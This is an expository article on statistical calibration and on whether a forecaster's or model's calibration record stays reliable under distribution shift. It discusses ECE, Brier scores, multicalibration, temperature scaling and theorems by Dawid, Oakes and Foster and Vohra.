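# Calibration Records and Reliability After a Regime Change

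## What calibration measures and how conditions can change

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a source states and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a central bank's range for next year's inflation, a hospital's model of heart-attack risk, an image classifier, or a language model that attaches a percentage to its answer. People who rely on such numbers usually look to the source's calibration record, the evidence of how well its past probabilities matched outcomes.

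A calibration record comes from particular cases at a particular time. A regime change is a change in the process that generates cases or outcomes, large enough that past data may no longer represent it. Examples include financial crises, pandemics, and the transfer of a medical model to a different hospital. Some hold that a good record carries over to the new conditions, some that it no longer applies, and some that the source must re-establish it with new outcomes. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "good", since a record can be good in several ways and a regime change can damage one without affecting another.

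### Reading a calibration record

An invented record of 100 rain forecasts shows the bookkeeping. The forecaster used only four probabilities.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Her 10%, 30% and 70% forecasts match the frequencies exactly. Her 90% forecasts were too confident.

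A reliability diagram plots such a table as a curve, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than stated, as with the 90% forecasts here. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide from the UK's national weather service, gives an example in which temperatures in the top fifth of the range had a stated probability of 65% and an actual frequency nearer 55%. Treating those 65% forecasts as 55% is a simple form of recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities to match observed outcomes without rebuilding the model.

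A histogram usually accompanies the curve and shows how often the source used each probability. The curve deserves less trust where there are only a few forecasts, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) advises in *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*.

Most sources use far more than four values, so analysts sort forecasts into bins of similar probability, and the choice of bins can greatly change the resulting diagram. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. For one forecasting method, using 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced three drastically different diagrams. Their approach lets an algorithm pick the bins, assuming that rain never becomes less frequent as its stated probability rises. They applied it to the European Centre's ensemble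 forecast, a set of simulated futures whose spread expresses uncertainty. When the stated chance was between about 17% and 38%, it rained 12.5% of the time, and when it was between about 40% and 81%, it rained 48% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over the bins. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, give the formula, which in its most common form is:

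ECE = (1/n) × Σₖ nₖ × |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here n is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, p̄ₖ the average stated probability in that bin and ȳₖ the share of its events that happened. In the rain table, only the 90% row has a gap. The gap is 0.10 and applies to 20 of the 100 days, so the ECE is 0.10 × 20/100 = 0.02. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Analysts usually use 10, 15 or 20, but there is no consensus on how many to use or where to put them.

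The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The rain record has a Brier score of 0.154, where lower scores are better. A forecaster minimises her expected score by stating the probability she believes, which makes the score hard to manipulate.

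Both numbers describe a source together with a population of cases. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) defines ECE with respect to a distribution, and its experiments show that the distribution can matter even without a regime change. A large image classifier trained long enough on a limited set of pictures has an ECE near zero on those pictures, but on new pictures from the same source its ECE is close to its error rate.

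### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

A second forecaster says "40%" every day. Rain fell on 40 of the 100 days, so she is perfectly calibrated. Her reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and her ECE is 0, better than the 0.02 of the first forecaster, who varied her probabilities. Yet she has only restated the base rate, and nobody could use her forecasts to choose a day for a picnic. The Brier score reflects this difference, since hers is 0.240, worse than the first forecaster's 0.154.

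Other calibration measures share this weakness. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always stating the base rate does at least as well as honest forecasting on every calibration measure known before the one that paper proposes. With ECE, this happens because of sampling noise. An honest forecaster uses many different probabilities, each for only a few outcomes, so the observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by chance. A constant forecast reduces this noise by pooling all the outcomes under one probability.

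The base-rate forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen rainy day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen dry day, with ties counting half. The varying forecaster has an AUC of 0.83, and the base-rate forecaster has 0.50, the value for pure guessing. AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so if the varying forecaster halved all her probabilities, she would ruin her calibration but her AUC would still be 0.83.

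The Brier score combines the two qualities, and statisticians can pull them apart again:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate, here 0.240. Recalibrating the first forecaster's 90% days to 80% would lower her score from 0.154 to 0.152, so miscalibration adds 0.002 to her score. Discrimination accounts for the difference between 0.240 and 0.152, which is 0.088.

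Real forecasters can rank differently on calibration and discrimination. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had half the miscalibration of the Royal Observatory of Belgium (0.007 against 0.014), but the Belgian forecasts had better discrimination (0.053 against 0.035) and a better Brier score (0.172 against 0.184). The Korean agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin but a worse logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit, and the agency's was infinite because it had given zero probability to an outcome that then happened. Which forecaster has the better record can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

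Many forecasts of inflation, temperature or wind speed are given as ranges. The basic check is to compare their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges, with the stated share. For example, 90% ranges should contain about 90% of outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are or, for forecasts given as probabilities, how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. It depends on the forecasts alone, so a source can be very sharp and wrong.

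Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used a simulation of 10,000 forecasts to distinguish coverage (how often a forecast range contains the outcome) from sharpness (how narrow the range is). Each outcome came from a bell curve whose centre changed each time. An ideal forecaster always knew the centre, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes, the equivalent of a base rate. Their 90% ranges covered nearly the same share of outcomes, 90.0% and 90.7%, but the ideal forecaster's ranges averaged 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's 4.65.

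The same simulation included a case based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One always centres the range half a unit too high, another centres it half a unit too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes it too wide. Together, their 90% ranges cover 89.5% of outcomes because their errors offset one another. If the student who forecasts too high took over all the work, coverage would drop to about 86%, even though no student was forecasting any worse than before. A good aggregate record can therefore depend on a mix of errors that may change under new conditions.

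### How conditions can change

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration error as a measure of how easily one can tell the world a predictor hypothesises from the real one. In those terms, a regime change alters the real world and leaves the hypothesised one where it was. What happens to calibration depends on which part of the real world moved. Machine-learning researchers distinguish three cases, and the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* has a homely example of each:

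- **Covariate shift.** The mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each outcome given the input does not. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and its users then feed it cartoons.
- **Label shift.** The base rates of the outcomes change, but what each outcome looks like does not. A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same.
- **Concept shift.** The relation between inputs and outcomes changes. The right name for a soft drink differs from one part of the United States to another.

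*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that covariate and label shift have opposite effects on clinical models. Suppose that, under label shift, a disease's prevalence rises from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. Each patient's odds also triple, so a patient whose symptoms used to mean a 25% chance of disease now has a 50% chance. The model's probabilities are all too low, but discrimination does not change because the patients' ranking by risk stays the same.

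Under covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the chance of the outcome for a patient with given characteristics does not, so a model that estimated those chances correctly still does. Its discrimination can change, because in some populations it is harder to tell patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. If a specialist clinic sees mostly patients with risks near 50%, even a model that estimates every risk correctly will separate them poorly.

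The evidence for this pattern in practice is partial. Van Amsterdam used 1,170 later validation studies of 342 models from a registry of cardiovascular models. AUC varied between the original study and later ones about eight times as much for models that predict future illness as for models that diagnose present illness. This fits the theory, because covariate shift is the likelier change for models that predict future illness, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic. The study could not test the claim that calibration survives covariate shift, because the registry held no quantitative data on calibration.

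That claim also depends on two conditions. First, the new inputs must lie within the range of the old ones, and cartoons arguably fall outside the range of photographs. Second, the stated probability must have been right for every kind of input, whereas an ordinary record checks only that it was right on average among cases given the same probability. The forecaster who always says 40% passes the ordinary check. But in a season with more cloudy days, when it rains 60% of the time, her forecast is 20 points too low, even though a cloudy day is exactly as likely to bring rain as before.

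No comparable guarantee exists under concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of dataset shift because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned between inputs and labels. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, a classifier would receive the same pictures as before, and only new labels would show that its answers were now wrong.

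Conditions can also change in different ways depending on whether a source stays in place over time or moves to a new domain. A search engine built for American users and launched in Britain has moved to a new domain. A spam filter stays in place while spam changes, and its operators can watch the change message by message. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembled five datasets of change over time, including patient prognosis and news classification, and found that performance dropped by an average of 20% on data from outside the training period. Timestamps let a model learn from past trends, which a jump between domains does not allow. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) objects that Wild-Time treats change over time as jumps between domains and so discards its continuity. Results from one setting may not transfer to the other.

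Conditions can also change at different speeds. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, contrast sudden drift, such as the change in consumer behaviour when COVID-19 arrived, with slower kinds. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines the slower kinds more precisely. In gradual drift, each case comes from either an old process or a new one running alongside it, so an old record still describes some of the cases. In incremental drift, a single process changes a little at each step, so the record becomes slightly wrong about every case. Processes can also recur, as seasons do, and then an old record may be more useful than a recent one.

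### Three things a record might predict

The question can now take an exact form. A source has a record from one regime and is issuing probabilities in another, where few or no outcomes have come in. The old record might support a prediction about any of the following:

- the level of the probabilities, meaning whether a stated 70% will still come true about 70% of the time;
- the ranking of cases, meaning whether the cases with higher probabilities will still be the likelier ones;
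- the ranking of rival forecasters, meaning whether the source with the better score before will have the better score again.

Forecast users have different needs. Triage in an emergency department depends mostly on how cases are ranked, while a doctor deciding whether a patient's risk of heart disease justifies treatment needs an accurate estimate of that risk. Someone choosing between two forecasting services needs to know which will perform better.

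The two rain forecasters illustrate how these predictions differ. Suppose a concept shift makes rain more likely under the same skies. The varying forecaster issues the same numbers as before, but rain now follows 30% of her 10% forecasts, 50% of her 30% forecasts, 85% of her 70% forecasts and 95% of her 90% forecasts. The constant forecaster still forecasts 40%.

| | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
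| Varying forecaster, before | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.154 |
| Constant forecaster, before | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| Varying forecaster, after | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.198 |
| Constant forecaster, after | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.276 |

Neither forecaster's probabilities can be taken at face value any longer. The varying forecaster still separates wet days from dry ones nearly as well as before, and she is still the better of the two. A different concept shift would reverse that ranking. If rain fell on 40% of days regardless of how the sky looked, her AUC would drop to 0.50 and her Brier score would worsen to 0.346. The constant forecaster's Brier score would stay at 0.240, with forecasts that were perfectly calibrated but still uninformative.

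## The view that a good record carries over

Both rain forecasters lost their calibration when rain became more likely under the same skies. Under covariate shift, where the mix of skies changes but the chance of rain under each kind of sky does not, a forecaster who knew those chances would have stayed calibrated. The view that a good record carries over builds on this guarantee. Its defenders hold that many real changes are mostly changes in the mix of cases, and that a broad enough record can show whether a source will stay reliable through them.

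### The condition under which calibration survives

Let X be the inputs, Y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and f(x) the probability the source states when the inputs are x. The guarantee needs two conditions:

- f(x) = P_old(Y = 1 | X = x) for every x, so the source stated the true chance for every input under the old regime;
- P_new(Y = 1 | X = x) = P_old(Y = 1 | X = x), so the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

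Now take all the new cases that receive the same stated probability p. They may differ in many ways, but each of them has a true chance of exactly p. The share that happen is, in expectation, the average of those chances:

P_new(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = average of f(x) over new cases with f(x) = p = p

The new mix of inputs only sets the weights in this average, and the weights make no difference because every term equals p.

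The forecaster who always says 40% fails the first condition, and the guarantee does not cover inputs outside the old range. A less obvious requirement is that the inputs capture everything relevant whose distribution might change. Suppose a forecaster sees only clouds. On cloudy days it rains 90% of the time if the air pressure is falling and 30% of the time if it is steady, and pressure falls on half of all cloudy days. Her forecast of 60% for a cloudy day is then correct. The next year pressure falls on three-quarters of cloudy days, so the chance of rain on a cloudy day rises to 75%, although the physics of rain has not changed. This is covariate shift for a forecaster with a barometer, who stays calibrated, but concept shift for the one who sees only clouds, whose 60% forecast is now 15 points too low.

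Causal knowledge can give us reason to expect the relation between inputs and outcome to hold in a new setting. Van Amsterdam starts from the principle that the mechanism turning causes into effects does not depend on how common the causes are. A hospital sees more high-risk patients than a general practitioner does, but two patients with the same age, cholesterol and other relevant risk factors may well face the same risk of a heart attack in either place. The argument fails if the setting affects the outcome, as it would if one hospital treated identical patients better. It also fails if a hidden common cause links the inputs to the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so their predictive value depends on how many people smoke.

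### Calibration across several domains

Nobody observes the true chance for each input, so a record can only test the first condition indirectly. A broad record tests it better than a narrow one. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that gives a group of patients a 90% chance of being ill. In one hospital 85% of them are ill, and in another 95%. If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled record, but its forecast would be five points off if all the patients came from one hospital. A classifier that was calibrated in each hospital separately would stay calibrated for any mix of their patients.

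Wald and colleagues argue that a classifier's calibration across several domains is also evidence about its reliability in other domains. A difference in calibration between hospitals suggests that the classifier is using features whose link to illness varies from place to place. In their lung-cancer example, smoking, a cause of the disease, and infections visible on a chest X-ray, an effect of it, have the same relation to cancer everywhere. Marks that technicians put on the X-rays may also correlate with cancer, but that correlation depends on the hospital. The analysis assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital does not directly affect the outcome.

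The paper's main theorem concerns linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability. The features follow bell curves, and d of them are unreliable, meaning their relation to the outcome differs between domains. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated in more than 2d training domains, its weight on every unreliable feature must be zero. With five unreliable features, for example, eleven hospitals are enough. The hospitals must also differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways, as almost every set of hospitals does. Each hospital adds a constraint on the weights, and with enough hospitals, only zero weights on the unreliable features satisfy every constraint. The classifier is then calibrated in every other domain of this kind. A companion theorem covers linear predictions of a quantity, where calibration across enough domains also forces the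 weights on the causes to take their true values.

Wald and colleagues tested the idea beyond linear models. One task used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour predicted the digit in the training domains, but the relationship was reversed in the test domain. They trained 300 models using three methods and measured each model's expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out data from the training domains. The correlation between average ECE and accuracy in the test domain was −0.92, so better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate there.

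They also added a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. On satellite photographs of land use, this raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy at detecting tumours rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, but that gain is less certain because the ordinary models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over only four runs.

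These main results measure accuracy in new domains. They are good evidence that calibration across domains indicates that a model relies on stable relations, but weaker evidence that its predictions made with 90% confidence will still be right 90% of the time. Wald and colleagues treat their theorems, which assume linear models and unlimited data, as motivation for the method rather than a full justification.

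A later comparison gave mixed results. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) used the same penalty to estimate poverty in new countries from satellite images. When they could tune the penalty on data from unseen countries, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.51, matching the best method they tried. Without such data, the correlation fell to 0.46, slightly below the 0.48 of ordinary training, though the margins of error are wider than these differences. The penalty still beat ordinary training on personal incomes without data from the target.

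### Multicalibration and universal adaptability

Analysts can split a record by hospital label or by the inputs. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be calibrated within each of many overlapping subgroups, such as women, people over 65 and women over 65. They were concerned about discrimination by algorithms.

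Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, found that the same property protects against changes in the population. Their reasoning treats a change of mix as a change of weights. If people over 65 are twice as common in a new population, an average over that population counts each of them twice as heavily as before. Let w(x) be how many times more common people with inputs x are in the new population than in the old. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, then:

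average of (Y − f(X)) in the new population = average of w(X) × (Y − f(X)) in the old population

The right-hand side uses only old outcomes, so an analyst who knew w could check the model before the change. Nobody knows w in advance, but the analyst can check a collection of plausible weightings and correct the model until the average error is at most some small α under each. If the new population's w is in the collection, the model's average prediction for that population will be wrong by at most α.

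The standard alternative, propensity scoring, estimates w separately for each new population, using a sample of that population's inputs. Kim and colleagues call a model universally adaptable if its estimates are nearly as good as those from propensity scoring for any target population. They prove that the extra error is at most α plus a term for how badly the collection fits the real shift.

The theorem covers only the average prediction, so a model could pass while its 90% forecasts were too high and its 10% forecasts too low. Calibration at each stated probability needs a stricter check that applies the weightings separately to the cases given that probability. Ye and Li (2026) proved in *Multicalibration Boosting* that this kind of calibration carries over to a new population, up to an error that grows with the distance between the true weighting and the nearest one in the collection.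 *HappyMap* (2023) extends universal adaptability to uncertainty ranges.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on 15-year death rates in two American health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died, and the target had 19,738, of whom 17.6% died. Using the source's death rate for the target would have been off by 10.1 percentage points. An ordinary machine-learning model trained on the source was off by 1.1 points, and its multicalibrated version was off by 0.5. Propensity scoring was off by 2.4 points, but a hybrid that combined it with the machine-learning model was off by only 0.4.

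Some of the larger differences were in subgroups. Among people aged 18 to 24, 2.2% died. The ordinary model overestimated their death rate by 6.0 percentage points and the multicalibrated one by 1.8. Multicalibration reduced the error in 11 of the 12 subgroups but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points among people aged 75 and over.

How well a correction works depends on the choice of weightings. In another test, Kim and colleagues used survey data on voting and artificially exaggerated the difference between source and target. A version that checked weightings built from decision trees kept its error low when the shift also had the form of a decision tree, but made considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth logistic curve. By contrast, in Ye and Li's simulations with irregular shifts, simple linear corrections helped little and trees helped much more. When Ye and Li withheld the variables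 that defined the groups, no correction reduced the groups' errors much. As in the barometer problem, an analyst cannot check a weighting on something the record leaves out.

Calibrating a predictor across many groups also has drawbacks. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues note in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) that learning a multicalibrated predictor takes a lot of data and computation. Ye and Li found that dividing the data into many small groups can slightly worsen overall accuracy.

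### Recalibrating for a domain nobody has seen

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, turned the idea into a practical recalibration method. They describe 20 hospitals that share a diagnostic model, and ask how to make its confidence reliable at a 21st. The usual tool, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores for the possible answers by a number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer ranks first.

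One temperature for all domains can leave large errors in each. Yu and colleagues instead find the best temperature for each known domain, then fit a regression that predicts the temperature from the model's internal representation of an input. The regression gives each new image its own temperature without requiring a domain label.

They tested this on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, on microscope images of cells from different experiments, and on landmark photographs from different clients of a shared system. The results for one widely used network, ResNet-50, are average ECEs per domain:

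| | Unseen domains, no recalibration | Unseen domains, one temperature | Unseen domains, multi-domain method | Known domains, multi-domain method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 6.87% | 5.70% | 4.55% | 3.84% |
| Cell images | 26.22% | 13.78% | 5.25% | 2.85% |
| Landmarks | 11.36% | 10.75% | 9.76% | 9.90% |

The cell images are the most impressive case, because four known experiments were enough to cut the error on 14 new ones by more than half compared with a single temperature. That was still nearly twice the error on the known experiments. The corrupted photographs were an easier test, because the known domains had the mildest and the most severe corruptions and the unseen ones lay between them. In each dataset the method beat a single temperature on more than half of the unseen domains and did slightly worse on the others.

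Yu and colleagues also derived a bound on the error in a new domain. The bound is the sum of the average error in the known domains, the distance between the new domain and the closest mixture of known ones, and terms for limited data and for whether any single recalibration rule suits both the new domain and that mixture. A 21st hospital that resembles a mixture of the other 20 should therefore add little error.

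Later work has concentrated on new domains that differ from the known ones. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration*, report that the multi-domain method still performs poorly when the difference is large. Using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, they found that a classifier tended to be overconfident about an image if altering the style changed its prediction. Their method favours temperatures that keep predictions consistent across styles, and its advantage was larger when the domains differed more. *Domain-adaptive and Subgroup-specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-distribution Calibration* (2024) found that different categories and confidence levels need different adjustments. Both methods work without outcomes from the new domain,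 so they too depend on the old data containing the right kind of variety.

### Records that span earlier changes

A forecaster may also work in several domains one after another. Suppose her 70% forecasts came true about 70% of the time in a dry decade, in a wet decade, and after she moved from the coast to the mountains. Her record then shows that she stayed calibrated when conditions changed. The objection that future days will not resemble past ones is not enough to dismiss this record, because the next change may still resemble the earlier ones.

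This argument does not require the forecaster to follow a fixed formula. The theorems treat f as a rule that stays the same, but a human forecaster may stay reliable through a change by updating quickly or by giving wider ranges when conditions look unfamiliar. A record that spans several changes tests her whole way of working, including how she reacts to change. It supports trusting her in the next regime only if she will work in the same way and get the same kind of feedback. A record that spans only a few changes is also a small sample.

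For a good record to carry over, the earlier changes must have been real. Van Amsterdam proposes that there is stronger evidence that a prediction model is robust if either its calibration or its discrimination changed between settings than if both stayed the same. If both held steady, the settings probably did not differ in any way that mattered, although van Amsterdam gives a contrived case in which two changes cancel out. For a model that predicts future illness from its causes, the encouraging pattern is a shift in discrimination (AUC) with steady calibration, which shows that the mix of patients changed but the model's predicted risks still matched observed rates.

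### What the old domains have to show

A sceptic can reply that the assumptions behind these results rule out the hardest cases. Kim and colleagues require the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, and Wald and colleagues do not allow the domain to act directly on the outcome. The theorems seem to help with concept shift only when the training domains already contain it.

The objection is partly right, but the old domains need to show only that a relation varies, not how far or in which direction it can go. Wald and colleagues considered a simplified version of the coloured-digits task, with two training domains in which colour predicts the label to different degrees. The only useful classifier that is calibrated in both domains ignores colour. It therefore stays calibrated even if the link between colour and label later reverses, a concept shift that neither training domain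 showed.

Wu and colleagues generalised the point by letting the weightings in multicalibration depend on outcomes as well as inputs. If the collection of weightings includes the one for a new regime, adjusting the stated probabilities cannot reduce the mean squared error there by more than 2√α. Recalibration is one such adjustment, so the predictor must already be close to calibrated in that regime. In practice, when the training domains had labels, Wu and colleagues built the collection by combining those domains' weightings. The combinations can have negative coefficients, so they cover some regimes that are not mixtures of the old ones.

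The objection still holds for a relation that never varied in the old domains. Suppose colour matched the label 90% of the time in every old domain. A classifier that used only colour and always stated 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated in each one. If the match then fell to 10% in a new domain, the classifier would be right only 10% of the time. Testing it on a hundred more domains like the old ones would not have revealed this risk.

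Requiring calibration under every possible shift would not solve this. Wu and colleagues point out that if the weightings can depend freely on the outcome, a calibrated predictor would have to know every outcome in advance, which is impossible when outcomes are partly random. We have to assume that some relations are fixed, and the reason for choosing them must come from outside the record. We have such a reason for the link between smoking and lung cancer, because smoking harms the lungs in the same way whichever hospital takes the X-ray. We have no similar reason to expect the link between cancer and a technician's marks to hold, even if it has been the same in every hospital so far.

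## The view that a record lapses when the regime changes

Suppose a model assigns every case a 50% chance of some event. The true chance is 30% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds. The event happens in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50% of cases, so the model's calibration record is perfect. If the second kind then grows to 90% of cases, the event happens in 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 70% = 66% of them, but the model still assigns 50%.

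A second model might also say 50% every time, but for cases that all have a true chance of 50%, like coin tosses. No change in the mix of those cases could affect its calibration. Yet before the regime change, the two models' records are indistinguishable, and more data would not help to tell them apart. After 10,000 cases, both would probably show an observed frequency within one percentage point of 50%. The models differ in the true chances of their individual cases, which neither record contains.

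Those who think a record lapses generalize from examples like this. They argue that a record is evidence about the process that produced it, and that once the process has changed, the record alone gives no reason to trust the source's probabilities. Several mathematical results seem to support this view, though most prove less than a quick reading suggests.

### What a coherent forecaster must believe

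Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers how a forecaster should regard her own future calibration. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no set of bets that she considers fair can guarantee her a loss. She is also Bayesian, meaning that she starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather and updates on what she observes. Each day she forecasts the next day's weather, knowing how all her earlier forecasts turned out.

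Now pick out some of her forecasts by any rule that does not look ahead at the outcomes, such as "days when she said about 30%" or "days after rain". Among the days picked up to day k, let pₖ be the share on which it rained and πₖ her average forecast. Dawid proved that if the rule never stops picking days, then according to her own probabilities:

pₖ − πₖ → 0 with probability 1

In other words, she must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. Dawid's example of maximum temperatures in Denver shows why. Each day the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. Her probability that the maximum will exceed it is one half whatever has happened so far, so to her the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If 80% of several thousand maximums exceeded her figure, she would have to attribute it to extraordinary luck.

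The forecaster cannot even use her record to recalibrate. If it rained on only 20% of the days when she said 30%, changing her next 30% forecast to 20% would give the same event two probabilities on the same information, because she already knew her record when she arrived at 30%.

Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible forecaster would rule out being so. He concluded that a forecaster should treat her own probabilities like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which people use "only tentatively, while it seems to be working".

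The theorem is about what the forecaster believes, and her beliefs may be absurd. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane noted that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is perfectly coherent. A forecaster's confidence that she will stay calibrated through a regime change is therefore no evidence that she will. The theorem also assumes that she learns the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without this feedback, a forecaster can expect to be calibrated only under further conditions. She is in much the same position just after a regime change, because few outcomes have come in.

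None of this counts against a forecaster with real skill. Dawid also showed that if the true process is among the possibilities she takes seriously, under mild technical conditions she will learn it and in fact be calibrated in the long run. In his example, she assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain. After r rainy days out of n, her forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the true chance if her assumption is right.

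A regime change can greatly extend that long run. Suppose it rained on 300 of the first 1,000 days and the chance of rain then jumps to 70%. Her forecast is 30% at the time of the change, about 34% after 100 more days, and only 50% after 1,000. A longer old record would make her adapt even more slowly. A forecaster who allowed for sudden changes would adapt faster, even though the two might have had almost identical records before the change.

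### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that there is no such forecaster. His proof uses her own forecasts against her. Whenever she states a probability x, the true chance of rain is f(x), where:

- f(x) = x + ½ if x is at most ½;
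- f(x) = 1 − x if x is above ½.

It therefore rains on 80% of the days when she says 30%, and on 30% of the days when she says 70%. The frequency of rain, f(x), never equals the forecast x, so any probability she keeps using will be wrong. Under a cruder rule, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) points out that every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points.

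*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) strengthened the result by showing that, for any forecasting system, calibration fails on typical infinite sequences. "Typical" here is a topological term, and a topologically typical set of sequences can have probability zero. Belot's theorem is therefore consistent with Dawid's, in which the forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated.

Oakes's theorem shows that no record could guarantee calibration under every possible future, but it gives no reason to think that calibration will fail in the next regime. His process needs the chance of rain to depend on the forecast, and real weather does not. The theorem is more worrying where people react to the probabilities. A spammer who studies a filter's scores can write messages that get low ones, so the filter may have a good record only because no spammer has tried this yet.

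### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Oakes's process has to respond to the forecast, and a forecaster can prevent this by choosing her forecasts partly at random. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who chooses the outcomes. Nature can always make the forecaster miscalibrated if she doesn't randomise, but a randomised method can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever sequence Nature picks.

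A later paper, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. The forecaster may state only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and her loss is her calibration error, measured with squared gaps. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, including any randomising. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps her expected loss to at most 1/k in a long enough game. By the minimax theorem of game theory, neither player gains from hearing the other's strategy first when both can randomise. So the forecaster has a randomised strategy that keeps her expected loss within the same limit without any announcement, and she can use it without knowing anything about the weather. She needs to randomise only slightly. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability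 Theorem*, a later paper by Foster, has her choose between two nearly equal probabilities, which hides only the last digit of her forecast.

Other tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra's later paper describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts. If someone who knew the true chances would pass such a test with very high probability, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can pass it with the same probability.

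A good calibration record does not prove that a source understands what it is forecasting, and *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats overall calibration as only a minimal "sanity check". Foster and Vohra distinguish calibration from a stronger property, merging. Calibration guarantees that past forecasts will match past outcomes at some distant date, while merging guarantees that forecasts will match future outcomes from some date on. Someone relying on a source after a regime change needs something closer to merging.

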